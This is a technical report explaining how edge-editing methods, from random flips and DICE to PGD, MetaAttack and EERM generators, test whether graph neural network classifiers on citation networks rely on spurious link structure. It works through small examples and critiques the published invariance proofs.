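# Edge editing as a test of whether graph node classifiers rely on spurious structure

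## Node classification and what an edge edit does

A graph is a set of objects (nodes) with links (edges) between some pairs of them. Citation networks, friendship networks and hyperlinked web pages are examples. A node classifier is a model that predicts a label for each node, such as a paper's subject area, from the node's own features and its links. The usual choice is a graph neural network (GNN), which computes each node's representation by repeatedly combining it with its neighbours' representations.

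Papers on one subject tend to cite each other, and that will probably stay true. But a classifier can also learn spurious structure, meaning link patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. One way to test for this is to change the links with an edge editor, which is any rule or trained model that chooses which links to add or delete. If accuracy falls on the edited graph, the classifier may have relied on the changed links. Whether that inference holds depends on how an edit changes the classifier's input, which a very small graph is enough to show.

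### A citation network as a matrix

Cora, the standard small example, contains 2,708 papers with 5,429 citation links between them. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject areas, which *Semi-Supervised Graph Learning Meets Dimensionality Reduction* (2022) lists as case-based methods, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, reinforcement learning, rule learning, and theory. Each paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record the words it contains.

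Two matrices hold all of this except the labels. The feature matrix X has one row per paper. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with a 1 where two papers are linked and a 0 elsewhere. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) ignores the direction of citations, so its A is symmetric, and most later work on Cora does the same.

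The graph convolutional network (GCN) classified 81.5% of Cora's test papers correctly in 2016, against 55.1% for a comparable network that used the words but not the links. Much of its accuracy therefore came from the links, which leaves it exposed to changes in them. On Cora-ML, a related citation dataset, *EvA* (2025) reports a GCN accuracy of 79.5% when a standard attack could change 1% of the links, and 65.5% when it could change 10%.

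### One edit by hand

Suppose five papers form a chain, with links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5. Papers 1, 2 and 3 are about neural networks, and papers 4 and 5 are about genetic algorithms. Each paper has one feature, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of its vocabulary comes from neural-network research.

The simplest form of neighbour averaging replaces each paper's score with the mean of its own score and its neighbours' scores. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) describes this rule as a close variant of the GCN, which weights the terms slightly differently. A real network then multiplies the mean by trained weights and applies a non-linear function. The classifier here omits these steps and predicts "neural networks" when the mean is above 0.5.

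For paper 3 the mean is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.53, and the prediction is right. Adding a link between papers 3 and 5 lowers the mean to (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.0) / 4 = 0.40, which makes the prediction wrong.

| Paper | Subject area | Own score | Mean before | Mean after adding 3–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | neural networks | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | neural networks | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 3 | neural networks | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
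| 4 | genetic algorithms | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 5 | genetic algorithms | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The edit does not change paper 3's words or subject. A classifier that used only each paper's own score would get all five right before and after the edit.

The example runs only one round, so the edit changes only the means of papers 3 and 5. GNNs usually run two or more rounds. In a second round, paper 2 averages over paper 3's new value, so its result drops from 0.72 to 0.67 even though its own links are unchanged. With K rounds, an edit can affect nodes up to K − 1 steps from either end of the changed link.

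### The edit formula and the edit budget

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, put additions and deletions into one formula. In the notation of Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, who use trained editors to vary the training data, it reads:

A' = A + B∘(Ā − A), where Ā = 11ᵀ − I − A

The term 11ᵀ is a matrix full of ones and I is the identity matrix, so Ā is the complement graph: it has a 1 wherever two different nodes have no link. Subtracting A leaves +1 for every absent link, −1 for every present one and 0 on the diagonal. B contains a 1 for each pair the editor has picked and 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Picking a pair therefore flips it. For the chain of five papers, with B marking only the pair 3–5 (in both orders, since the matrices are symmetric):

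```
     A                Ā − A                A'
 0 1 0 0 0       0 -1  1  1  1        0 1 0 0 0
 1 0 1 0 0      -1  0 -1  1  1        1 0 1 0 0
 0 1 0 1 0       1 -1  0 -1  1        0 1 0 1 1
 0 0 1 0 1       1  1 -1  0 -1        0 0 1 0 1
 0 0 0 1 0       1  1  1 -1  0        0 0 1 1 0
```

Had B marked 3–4 instead, the −1 in that position would have deleted the link, and paper 3's mean would have risen to 0.70.

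The edit budget is the maximum number or share of links an editor may change. It caps the number of pairs that the matrix B may mark. Five nodes form 10 pairs, so a budget of one edit allows 10 edited graphs. Cora's papers form about 3.67 million pairs, of which 5,429 are linked, so there are several hundred possible additions for every possible deletion.

The number of edits in a percentage budget depends on how edges are counted. *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion* (2026) lists 10,556 edges for the same 2,708-paper Cora, close to double the older figure, as one would get by counting each link once in each direction. A 5% budget is about 271 edits under the older count and 528 under the newer one.

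A budget for the whole graph also doesn't limit how many edits fall around any one node. In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, while the average paper in that dataset has 5.68 links. An editor that concentrates its changes can replace the entire neighbourhoods of many papers. Gosch et al. therefore add a local budget, which caps the changes around each node.

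The number of edge edits is hard to choose. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the trade-off for attacks on single nodes, where a small edit budget may leave the prediction unchanged and a large one makes the tampering easy to notice. A similar problem affects a reliance test, which is a comparison built to show whether predictions depend on a named part of the input. A null result means little if the test makes too few edits, but too many edits leave a graph that no longer resembles a citation network.

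### Homophily

Homophily is the share of links that join nodes with the same label:

h = (number of links between same-label nodes) / (number of links)

In the chain of five, three of the four links stay within a subject, so h = 0.75. Adding 3–5 lowers it to 3/5 = 0.60. Deleting 3–4 instead would have raised it to 1. Both edits use one unit of budget, but they change h in opposite directions.

Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, show why h is a poor measure for comparing datasets. If every node has exactly one neighbour from each class, its links carry no information about its label, yet h equals 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.5 with two classes and 0.14 with Cora's seven. They recommend adjusted homophily, which subtracts the value expected if link ends were paired at random and rescales the result so that the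 maximum is still 1. For the five papers, it falls from 0.47 to 0.17 after the edit, a steeper drop than h suggests. h is usually adequate for comparing a graph with an edited copy of itself, since the labels are the same in both.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distributions that training and test data come from. For graphs, the input is the pair (A, X) and the output is the set of labels Y. The joint distribution factors into P(A, X) and P(Y | A, X), and either factor can differ between training and test.

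In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A classifier might train on papers with few citations and be tested on heavily cited ones, while words and citations still point to the same subject areas. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same link can go with a different label. For example, nearly every paper citing a certain statistics textbook could be about probabilistic methods in the training years, but a few years later most papers citing it could be about reinforcement learning.

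How much either kind hurts depends on how the classifier was trained. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the training data. It therefore favours any pattern that lowers that average, whether or not the pattern will hold at test time.

Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*, a benchmark for shifts on graphs, built both kinds of shift from the same property of the same dataset and trained GCNs with ERM on each. On their version of Cora, with the number of links per paper as the shifting property, accuracy went from 72.3% on familiar data to 56.3% under covariate shift, and from 68.7% to 60.5% under concept shift. On a larger citation network split by publication year the order reversed, with a loss of 1.6 points under covariate shift and 7.4 under concept shift. (Their Cora is the full network of 19,793 papers in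 70 classes, so the figures do not compare with Kipf and Welling's.)

The two kinds of shift are hard to separate in practice. Gui and colleagues concede that their concept shifts also change the input distribution, because tying an irrelevant property to the label also ties it to everything else that goes with the label. *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) argues that one can properly build a pure version of either only on synthetic graphs or by appending artificial features.

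Edge edits have the same difficulty. In the original chain, paper 5 is the only one whose neighbours are mostly about genetic algorithms, and it is also about genetic algorithms. After the edit, paper 3 is the only one with such a majority, but it is about neural networks. The relation between neighbourhood and label has reversed, even though the editor changed no labels. Editing edges without changing labels always changes the inputs and will often cause some concept shift too.

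### Training and test data in one connected graph

Training and test data are harder to separate in a connected graph than in a collection of photographs, because each node's input includes values from its neighbours. If paper 2 is in the training set and paper 3 is in the test set, paper 2's mean still includes the 0.6 from paper 3.

Wu and colleagues handle this by treating each node and its surroundings, out to a fixed number of steps, as one data point, which they call an ego-graph. The distributions above are then distributions over ego-graphs. The ego-graphs still overlap. If they extend one step, paper 3's contains papers 2, 3 and 4, and paper 4's contains papers 3, 4 and 5.

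In the transductive setting, the overlap is deliberate. Kipf and Welling trained on 140 labels, 20 per class, but used every link and the words of all 2,708 papers, so the test papers were missing only their labels. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent during training. They either arrive later, as new papers do in a growing literature, or belong to a different graph. Hamilton and colleagues designed their method for this case.

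Gosch and colleagues prove that in the transductive setting a classifier can reach perfect robustness to test-time edits by memorisation. It stores the clean graph from training and uses it in place of any edited graph, so its predictions don't change. In their 2023 experiments on Cora, a flexible GNN kept almost constant accuracy under severe editing because its training had included guessed labels computed from the clean graph, and it had in effect memorised which words went with which guessed label. *EvA* (2025) also warns about this memorisation. Steady accuracy on an edited copy of the training graph is therefore weak evidence that a classifier does without the edited links in general. Withholding the test nodes from training removes this particular shortcut.

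### Edits before training and edits at test time

An editor can change edges before or after the classifier trains. Security researchers call the first poisoning and the second evasion. Xu and colleagues treat them as separate problems, with weights that adapt to the edits in poisoning and stay fixed in evasion.

In the five-paper example, the effect of adding the link 3–5 depends on whether it is added before or after training. If the cut-off is already fixed at 0.5, adding the link at test time lowers accuracy from five out of five to four. If the link is there from the start and training sets the cut-off, accuracy stays at five out of five, because the neural-network papers have means of 0.85, 0.77 and 0.40, the genetic-algorithm papers both have 0.27, and a cut-off of one third separates the two groups.

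Editing edges at test time tests reliance more directly than editing them before training. The weights are the same on both graphs, so any change in the predictions comes from the changed edges. Editing before training shows what a classifier learns from different edges, and a drop in performance could come from either the new weights or the new input.

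## What makes graph structure spurious

Editing links can show that a classifier uses them, but not whether they are spurious. Citation records contain errors, and many correct links carry little information about the label, but neither problem makes a link spurious.

### A definition tied to environments

An environment is a set of conditions that produce data, such as a year, a country or one setting of an editor. Take some pattern s in the links around a node, for example a citation to a particular textbook, and a set of environments E. The pattern is spurious with respect to E if two things hold:

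1. It predicts the label in the training environment e: P(y | s, e) ≠ P(y | e).
2. Its relation to the label is different in at least one other environment e′ in E: P(y | s, e′) ≠ P(y | s, e).

The table applies this to five invented patterns. In both environments, half of all papers are about neural networks. Each entry gives the share of papers with the pattern that are about neural networks.

| Pattern | Training environment | Test environment |
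|---|---|---|
| Strong and stable | 90% | 90% |
| Noisy | 80% | 80% |
| Weak | 55% | 55% |
| Irrelevant | 50% | 50% |
| Spurious | 90% | 40% |

The noisy pattern is the strong one with a quarter of its records replaced at random. A classifier should rely on it less than on the strong pattern, but equally in both environments. The weak pattern adds little information, but that information is reliable. The irrelevant pattern can mislead a classifier only through coincidences in a small training set. The strong and spurious patterns look identical in the training environment, so more data from it won't distinguish them.

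This comparison works only if the share of neural-network papers stays fixed. If the share rises from 50% to 70%, P(y | s) changes for nearly every pattern, including good ones.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "shortcut" only for a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. A classifier can ignore a spurious correlation in its dataset, so a reliance test looks for shortcuts rather than for spurious correlations alone. The paper also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing in front of water, from ones that data collection introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears mostly on pictures of one class.

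### The invariance and heterogeneity assumptions

Wu and colleagues build their method on two assumptions about a node's ego-graph G_v. Their invariance assumption is that some summary r of the ego-graph satisfies

P(y | r, e) = P(y | r) for every environment e, and y = c*(r) + n,

where c* is a fixed function and n is independent noise. In words, r predicts the label in the same way everywhere, and only random noise remains once r is known. An invariant feature is any part of the input with the first of these properties.

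Their heterogeneity assumption is that the ego-graph consists of r and a remainder r̄, and that P(y | r̄, e) can change arbitrarily between environments. This is stronger than the definition above, which requires only some change.

The construction of r starts from a transformed version of each node's features and pools these over every neighbour, layer by layer. The assumption therefore separates stable from unstable node features but doesn't classify links this way. An editor that rewires a node's neighbourhood will usually change both r and r̄.

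### A linear example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two features per node:

y_v = mean of x¹ over N_v + n¹_v

x²_v = mean of y over N_v + n²_v + ε

N_v contains the node and its direct neighbours, and n¹ and n² are standard normal noise. The term ε shifts x² by an amount that varies across environments with mean zero and variance σ². In the citation example, x¹ is a paper's publication venue and x² is its citation index, which depends on the subject area and the environment.

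The model predicts a number, ŷ_v = mean of (θ₁x¹ + θ₂x²) over N_v, and the ideal weights [θ₁, θ₂] are [1, 0]. Their Proposition 1 gives the weights that ERM finds:

[θ₁, θ₂] = [(1 + σ²)/(2 + σ²), 1/(2 + σ²)]

The errors below follow from the same algebra. The last column is for a new environment where ε = 3.

| σ² | θ₁ (invariant) | θ₂ (spurious) | Mean squared error in training | Squared error at ε = 3 |
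|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.56 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ideal weights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

ERM in effect averages two estimates of y. The estimate from x¹ has error n¹, with variance 1, and the estimate from x² has error n² + ε, with variance 1 + σ². The best average weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, so θ₂ shrinks as σ² grows. When the environments barely differ, x² is almost as accurate as x¹ and gets almost half the weight.

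So reliance is greatest when the training data show the least sign of it. At σ² = 0.1, the ERM weights cut training error nearly in half relative to the ideal weights, but do two and a half times worse at ε = 3. Node classifiers often train on a single graph from one environment, which has no variation to discourage the use of x².

Proposition 2's remedy is to minimise the variance of the risk (the average loss) across environments during training, which makes [1, 0] the unique optimum. The prediction error contains the term θ₂ε, so the risk generally varies with the environment unless θ₂ is zero.

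### Gaps in the two proofs

Both propositions need qualification. In proving the first, Wu and colleagues replace the averaged spurious feature with y_v + n² + ε, its value for a single node. But the set-up averages neighbours' labels to produce x², and the model then averages x², so the stated weights are exact only when each node is its own sole neighbour.

Suppose the nodes form separate groups of m, with every node in a group linked to all the others, and ε takes one value per environment. The weight on the spurious feature is then 1/(2 + mσ²). With σ² = 1 and groups of five, the weight is 0.14 instead of 0.33, because the averaged labels contain less of each node's own noise. Less variation between environments still means more reliance on the spurious feature.

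Proposition 2 is too strong as stated. With θ₂ = 0, the risk is (θ₁ − 1)² times the mean square of the averaged x¹, plus 1. If that mean square is the same in every environment, so is the risk, for any value of θ₁, and a model that ignores its input also reaches the optimum. This is hard to see in the published proof, which replaces the square of an expected loss with an expected fourth power. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reworks the example without a graph and also derives only θ₂ = 0 for variance minimisation.

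The result also holds only if the size of ε varies across environments. If two environments have ε = +1 and ε = −1, with σ² = 1, the ERM weights [0.67, 0.33] in the version without a graph give a risk of 0.67 in both. The variance in risk is then zero, even though the model relies substantially on x². Equal performance across environments therefore does not prove invariance.

In practice, Wu and colleagues minimise the variance plus β times the mean risk, over environments that their editors generate. The mean term determines θ₁ but also moves θ₂ away from zero. With normally distributed ε, σ² = 1 and β = 0.1, the weight on the spurious feature in the version without a graph is 0.21, which is lower than ERM's 0.33 but still well above zero.

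### How neighbours' labels carry spurious information

Wang and colleagues extend the linear example to deeper neighbourhoods:

Y = Ãᵏ X₁ + n₁, X₂ = Ãᵐ Y + n₂ + ε

Ã is a normalised adjacency matrix with a self-link for every node, so multiplying by Ãᵏ averages over k steps. The links can also differ between environments. The paper uses this setup to model concept shift, in which the relationship between X₂ and the label changes.

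For covariate shift they use X₂ = n₂ + ε, which is unrelated to the label. They still call X₂ spurious, but by this report's definition it is an irrelevant feature whose distribution shifts. It harms predictions only if the classifier has given it some weight, for instance because of a chance correlation with the label in the training data.

Their main practical idea is the neighbourhood label distribution, the share of each class among a node's neighbours. Two neural-network papers might each have four neighbours, two of them on neural networks. If the remaining two are about theory for the first paper and genetic algorithms for the second, the papers have the same share of same-class links (homophily) but receive different averaged features. An editor could replace a theory neighbour with a genetic-algorithms one without changing homophily.

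Under concept shift, a neighbour's label is correlated with its spurious features, so the mix of other-class neighbours indicates which spurious features reach a node. Under covariate shift, labels don't indicate spurious features, but changing the mix still changes the averaged input.

Wang and colleagues checked both claims on Cora. For concept shift, they trained a GNN to predict the environment and used its internal representation as a stand-in for spurious features. In most classes, the more two nodes differed in their other-class neighbours, the more their representations tended to differ. For covariate shift, they used a network that was given only the neighbours' features, compared pairs of nodes with equal numbers of same-class neighbours, and found a similar trend.

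They treat the share of same-class neighbours differently because it also correlates with the invariant features. The evidence for this correlation is weaker because they extracted the "invariant" features with a variance penalty, the same kind of method that their theory shows can rely on spurious features.

### Why standard invariance penalties fail on graphs

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises a model if its final layer could lower the loss by adapting to any one environment. Variance-risk extrapolation (VREx) penalises differences in loss between environments, as in Proposition 2. Wang and colleagues argue that both methods can work on data without links, where the model only has to choose weights for its features.

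A GNN must also find the right depth. Suppose the label depends on neighbours out to k steps and the network averages over s steps. With θ₂ = 0, and leaving aside the trivial θ₁ = 0, IRM requires in each environment that

θ₁ = (Ãᵏ X₁)ᵀ(Ãˢ X₁) / ‖Ãˢ X₁‖²

If s = k, this is 1 everywhere. Otherwise it depends on the links, which differ by environment, so no single θ₁ works in every environment. The penalty also does little to help the network find k. At certain settings of the lower layers, the gradients of those layers are proportional to those of the top weights and add no new constraints. Solutions with θ₂ ≠ 0 then exist for both penalties. The theorem doesn't show that training will reach one, and θ₂ = 0 is still a solution for VREx.

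Their alternative, cross-environment intra-class alignment (CIA), pulls together the representations of same-class nodes from different environments. A variant, CIA-LRA, needs no environment labels. It aligns nearby same-class nodes, giving most weight to pairs whose other-class neighbours differ but whose shares of same-class neighbours are similar. It also learns a mask over the links, since only some of a neighbourhood's links may be stable.

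The 2024 experiments tested a GCN and a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, on the GOOD benchmark. The figures are test accuracies averaged over six dataset splits for each kind of shift.

| Training method | GAT, covariate | GAT, concept | GCN, covariate | GCN, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.7% | 59.6% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| IRM | 57.6% | 59.5% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
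| VREx | 58.5% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 61.0% |
| CIA | 59.7% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| CIA-LRA | 61.9% | 63.0% | 59.8% | 65.3% |

IRM and VREx stay within a point of ERM throughout, which fits the theory. Most of CIA-LRA's 4.6-point advantage in the last column comes from a synthetic dataset (82.1% to 94.5%) and a set of university web pages (27.5% to 36.7%). On an arXiv citation network split by year, the gain is 0.2 points.

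The editor-based method of Wu and colleagues did badly in these tests. On Cora split by number of links, with a GAT, its accuracy averaged 47.3% over the two kinds of shift, against 58.3% for ERM. Wang and colleagues had cut its generated environments from ten to seven and its adversarial steps from five to one to save time and memory, which may have lowered its accuracy. Replacing its variance penalty with CIA raised accuracy to 57.3%, still slightly below ERM. The penalty was therefore probably not the only problem, and the generated environments may have been another.

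### Three hard cases

Homophily that weakens over time can count as spurious and still be useful to a classifier. Suppose each paper has three neighbours, and each neighbour independently shares its subject with probability h. With two subjects, the majority subject among the neighbours is correct 97% of the time at h = 0.9, 78% at h = 0.7 and 35% at h = 0.4. If h falls from 0.9 in the training years to 0.7 later, the pattern is spurious under the definition, but a classifier with no other information should still follow the majority, with less confidence. A classifier that also has the paper's words should give them more weight. Following the majority is worse than guessing only when h is below 0.5.

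A yes-or-no label is too crude here, and it would be better to report how much the relation changed and whether it reversed. This case is hypothetical. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy fell on later arXiv papers, but something other than weaker homophily could be the cause.

Papers in all subjects might cite the same dataset paper, making it a hub. If all subjects cite it at the same rate within each environment, its links are irrelevant to the label rather than spurious. They can still cause errors: in the previous section's chain of five papers, linking every paper to a hub with a score of 0.3 lowers paper 3's mean from 0.53 to 0.475, so the classifier mislabels it. Deleting the hub's links would then raise accuracy without revealing any spurious reliance. The links become spurious only if one subject dominates the hub's citations in training but not elsewhere.

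The same link pattern can be causal in one domain and incidental in another. In one social network, people might take up running because their friends run. In another, the site might suggest runners to each other as friends. Both networks would show links between runners. If the second site changes its suggestion rule, the relation between links and running changes there but not in the first network. The pattern is then invariant across years in the first network and spurious across years in the second, so we can't say whether it is spurious without specifying the environments.

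### Whether "spurious" needs a set of environments

Most machine-learning papers leave the environments vague. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, examined 287 papers and found that 44% appealed to whether a correlation generalises, 36% to whether it is relevant to the task, and only 4% to causation. They point out that no correlation holds in every possible distribution. Requiring a pattern to generalise everywhere would therefore make every pattern spurious, so researchers have to choose which distributions count.

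In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually defined as one that isn't causal. This definition counts some reliable predictors as spurious. Bell and Wang use the example of tides and moonlight. Neither causes the other, but one reliably predicts the other because both depend on the phase of the moon. A node classifier could safely use a non-causal link pattern of that kind. The definition also still requires a choice of environments, because testing for causation means asking what would happen under some intervention, and each intervention is effectively another environment.

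Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that an algorithm can't find the spurious patterns in pooled data without further assumptions. In their example, two binary features agree with the label 75% and 85% of the time. The data could come from two environments where the first feature agrees 75% of the time in both, while the second agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The same data could also come from two environments where the second feature agrees 85% of the time in both, while the first agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. The pooled frequencies are the same in both cases, but the spurious feature, whose agreement varies between environments, is a different one in each.

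*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes a method that tries to infer environments by splitting the data so that a reference model violates invariance as much as possible. This works best when the reference model relies entirely on spurious features. Lin and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on coloured handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 67.2% when digit shape was the invariant feature and 17.8% when colour was. IRM with the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

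In *SCL-GNN*, Zhang and Dai (2026) propose a definition of spurious features in graphs that doesn't require a distribution shift. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with a label but can't help the model predict that label correctly. In their example, a network of researchers, being a student happens to correlate with studying AI, so a classifier misjudges an AI researcher in industry.

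If students are more likely to study AI in both the training and test data, a classifier that uses this link will be more accurate on average, even though it will be wrong about some people. Calling the link spurious then requires a further reason, such as concern for how the classifier treats researchers in industry, which amounts to defining them as a separate environment. If the link is a coincidence of the training sample, the problem is ordinary overfitting.

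The environments in an edge-editing test are the original graph and any graph the editor can produce within its edit budget. A pattern that is spurious across those graphs may be stable across the years or countries where people will use the classifier, and the reverse can also happen.

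## How edge editors choose their edits

An editor's rule for picking node pairs determines which graphs it can produce. The simplest rules pick pairs at random or by their nodes' labels. Others use the gradient of a classifier's loss, and some editors are models with their own trainable parameters.

### Random flips and DICE

A random editor does not optimise its choices and needs only the list of links. It stays within its budget by stopping after a set number of flips. If it draws uniformly from all pairs of papers in Cora, nearly every flip adds a link. Experimenters can avoid this by setting separate rates for additions and deletions. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports results for random deletions, random additions and an equal mixture of the two.

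DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", also chooses edits at random, but it only deletes links between nodes with the same label and only adds links between nodes with different labels. In the chain of five papers, it can edit eight of the ten pairs, with three possible deletions and five possible additions. It can't delete 3–4, which joins papers on different subjects, or add 1–3, which would join two neural-network papers.

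Each DICE edit lowers homophily (h). If there are as many deletions as additions, the total number of links stays the same and h falls by half the budget, so a 10% budget lowers Cora's homophily from about 0.81 to 0.76.

DICE requires the label of every node it might edit. Someone designing a test has these labels, but an attacker usually has to guess the labels of the test nodes. DICE and a random editor both choose edits without using a classifier, which makes them useful for comparing classifiers.

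### PGD: following the gradient of a trained classifier

A gradient editor treats each link as a number that can vary continuously and asks how the classifier's output would respond to a small change. For paper 3 in the chain, the mean m₃ = 0.53 has three terms, and its derivative with respect to a link to paper j is

∂m₃/∂a₃ⱼ = (xⱼ − m₃) / 3

where xⱼ is paper j's score. The derivative is −0.18 for the absent link 3–5 and +0.09 for the existing link 2–3. An editor trying to lower the mean would therefore estimate that adding 3–5 does twice as much damage as deleting 2–3. In fact, either edit lowers the mean to 0.40. The gradient describes a tiny change in a link, whereas an edit moves it all the way from 0 to 1 or back, so gradient editors can rank edits wrongly.

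The best-known gradient editor for fixed weights is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack of Xu and colleagues. One version minimises the sum over nodes of

fᵢ = max{Z(i, correct class) − Z(i, best wrong class), −κ}

where Z is the probability the classifier gives to a class and κ is a margin of at least zero. With κ = 0, a node stops contributing once the classifier gets it wrong, so further edits go towards nodes that it still gets right. The editor works as follows:

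1. Give every pair of nodes a value s between 0 and 1 in place of a yes-or-no edit.
2. Move all the values a small step in the direction that lowers the attack loss.
3. If the total exceeds the budget, subtract the same amount from every value, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, until the total equals the budget. Then return to step 2.
4. After the last round, treat the values as probabilities and draw several sets of real edits. Keep the most damaging set that fits the budget.

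Suppose three node pairs have values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the budget is one edit. Subtracting 0.3 from each and raising the negative result to zero gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. A random draw then makes one edit 52% of the time, none 24% of the time and two 24% of the time. Two edits would exceed the budget, so the last step makes several draws and checks each one.

This version of PGD needs the classifier's trained weights. An attacker without them can train a surrogate model and use it to choose edits, as *Uncertainty-Matching Graph Neural Networks to Defend Against Poisoning Attacks* (2020) did. There are also fewer values to optimize if the editor has a single target. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* changes only the target node's own links, which on Cora would mean 2,707 values instead of 3.67 million.

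### MetaAttack: allowing for retraining

An editor that assumes the classifier's weights are fixed can waste edits if the classifier will train on the edited graph. In the chain of five papers, for instance, retraining the cut-off undoes the damage from adding edge 3–5.

Xu and colleagues handle retraining by alternating. A gradient step improves the classifier's weights on the current edited graph, and then a PGD step makes the graph harder for those weights. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, instead calculate how each edit would change the outcome of training. Their editor, usually called MetaAttack or Mettack, looks for the graph Ĝ that solves

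max over Ĝ of L(θ\*, Ĝ), where θ\* minimises L_train(θ, Ĝ)

L is the classifier's loss after training. A meta-gradient is the derivative of that loss with respect to something fixed before training. Researchers more often use meta-gradients to tune training settings such as the learning rate, but here the setting is the adjacency matrix A.

Computing the meta-gradient means tracing the effect of A back through every training step. With a single step of gradient descent, θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∂L_train/∂θ, it is

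dL/dA = ∂L/∂A + (∂L/∂θ₁)(∂θ₁/∂A), where ∂θ₁/∂A = −α ∂²L_train/∂A∂θ

The first term is the direct effect of the links with the weights held fixed, and PGD uses only this term. The second is the effect of the links on the weights. Each training step adds a contribution to the second term, so computing it over many steps takes a lot of time and memory. Zügner and Günnemann describe an approximation that avoids this computation by dropping the second term.

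MetaAttack adds or removes one link at a time. It multiplies each node pair's meta-gradient by +1 if the link is absent and −1 if it is present, then flips the pair with the highest result. It recomputes the meta-gradient after each flip and continues until its edit budget runs out. It also rejects edits that would leave a node with no links or noticeably change how links are distributed across nodes. The published formula uses the gradient of the attacker's loss, which has the opposite sign, so the rule as printed would pick the least damaging edits.

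The attacker needs the graph, the node features and the training labels, but not the classifier under attack. It uses a simplified GCN as a surrogate for that classifier, with two rounds of averaging and no non-linear step between them. Because the test labels are unknown, the attacker maximises the loss either on the training nodes or on the other nodes, using a model's predictions as their labels. In the 2019 experiments, some GCNs trained on the edited graphs did worse than a simple baseline that ignored links.

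### EERM: generators that maximise variance

Wu and colleagues train their editors alongside the classifier. Their method, Explore-to-Extrapolate Risk Minimization (EERM), has K editors, which they call context generators. Each one turns the training graph G into an edited copy with the same features X and labels Y. If L_k is the classifier's average loss on copy k, the two sides have these objectives:

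Generators: max over w₁, …, w_K of Var(L₁, …, L_K)

Classifier: min over θ of Var(L₁, …, L_K) + (β/K)(L₁ + … + L_K)

Here w_k is generator k's parameters, θ is the classifier's weights, and β sets how much the average loss counts. In the full two-level problem, the classifier minimises its objective on the copies that the best generators would produce. The generators are trained to produce copies on which the classifier's performance differs, and the classifier is trained to remove those differences while keeping its average loss low.

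Maximising the variance of the loss across copies does not necessarily maximise the loss. Four copies with a loss of 1.0 each have zero variance, but two copies at 0.2 and two at 1.0 have a variance of 0.16. A generator can therefore increase the variance by making the graph easier to classify, whereas PGD selects edits only to make it harder.

Each generator stores a score π_nm for every ordered pair of nodes. The probability that node n picks node m for an edit is

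p(n picks m) = exp(π_nm) / Σ_m′ exp(π_nm′)

The generator makes s draws for each node n, and these become the 1s in row n of the edit matrix B_k. The edit formula then flips the chosen node pairs.

Ordinary gradients can't train these scores because the draws are discrete, which leaves the loss without a useful slope. Raising a score from 0.50 to 0.51 usually leaves the drawn pairs, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Occasionally it swaps one pair for another, and the loss jumps.

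Wu and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method that doesn't need the derivative of the loss. It relies on the identity

∇E[R] = E[R · ∇ log p(A_k)]

where R is the reward for the edited graph A_k and p(A_k) is the product of the probabilities of all its draws. The probability changes smoothly with the scores, even though the draws don't. The generator can therefore draw a graph, measure its reward, and raise the probability of the same draws in proportion to that reward.

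Suppose a node has three possible partners, all with a score of 0, and the editor draws the first. The gradient of log p is 2/3 for the first score and −1/3 for each of the others. With a reward of 0.04 and a learning rate of 1, the scores become 0.027, −0.013 and −0.013, and the probability of drawing the first partner rises from 0.333 to 0.342.

In outline, the training loop is:

```
repeat until the classifier converges:
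    for t = 1 to T:
        for k = 1 to K:
            for each node n: draw s partners using row n of P_k
            B_k = 1 for each drawn pair, 0 elsewhere
            A_k = A + B_k ∘ (Ā − A)
            L_k = average loss of classifier θ on (A_k, X) with labels Y
        J1 = Var(L_1, ..., L_K)
        for k = 1 to K:
            P_k = P_k + α_g · J1 · ∇ log p(A_k)
    J2 = J1 + β · mean(L_1, ..., L_K)
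    θ = θ − α_f · ∇ J2
```

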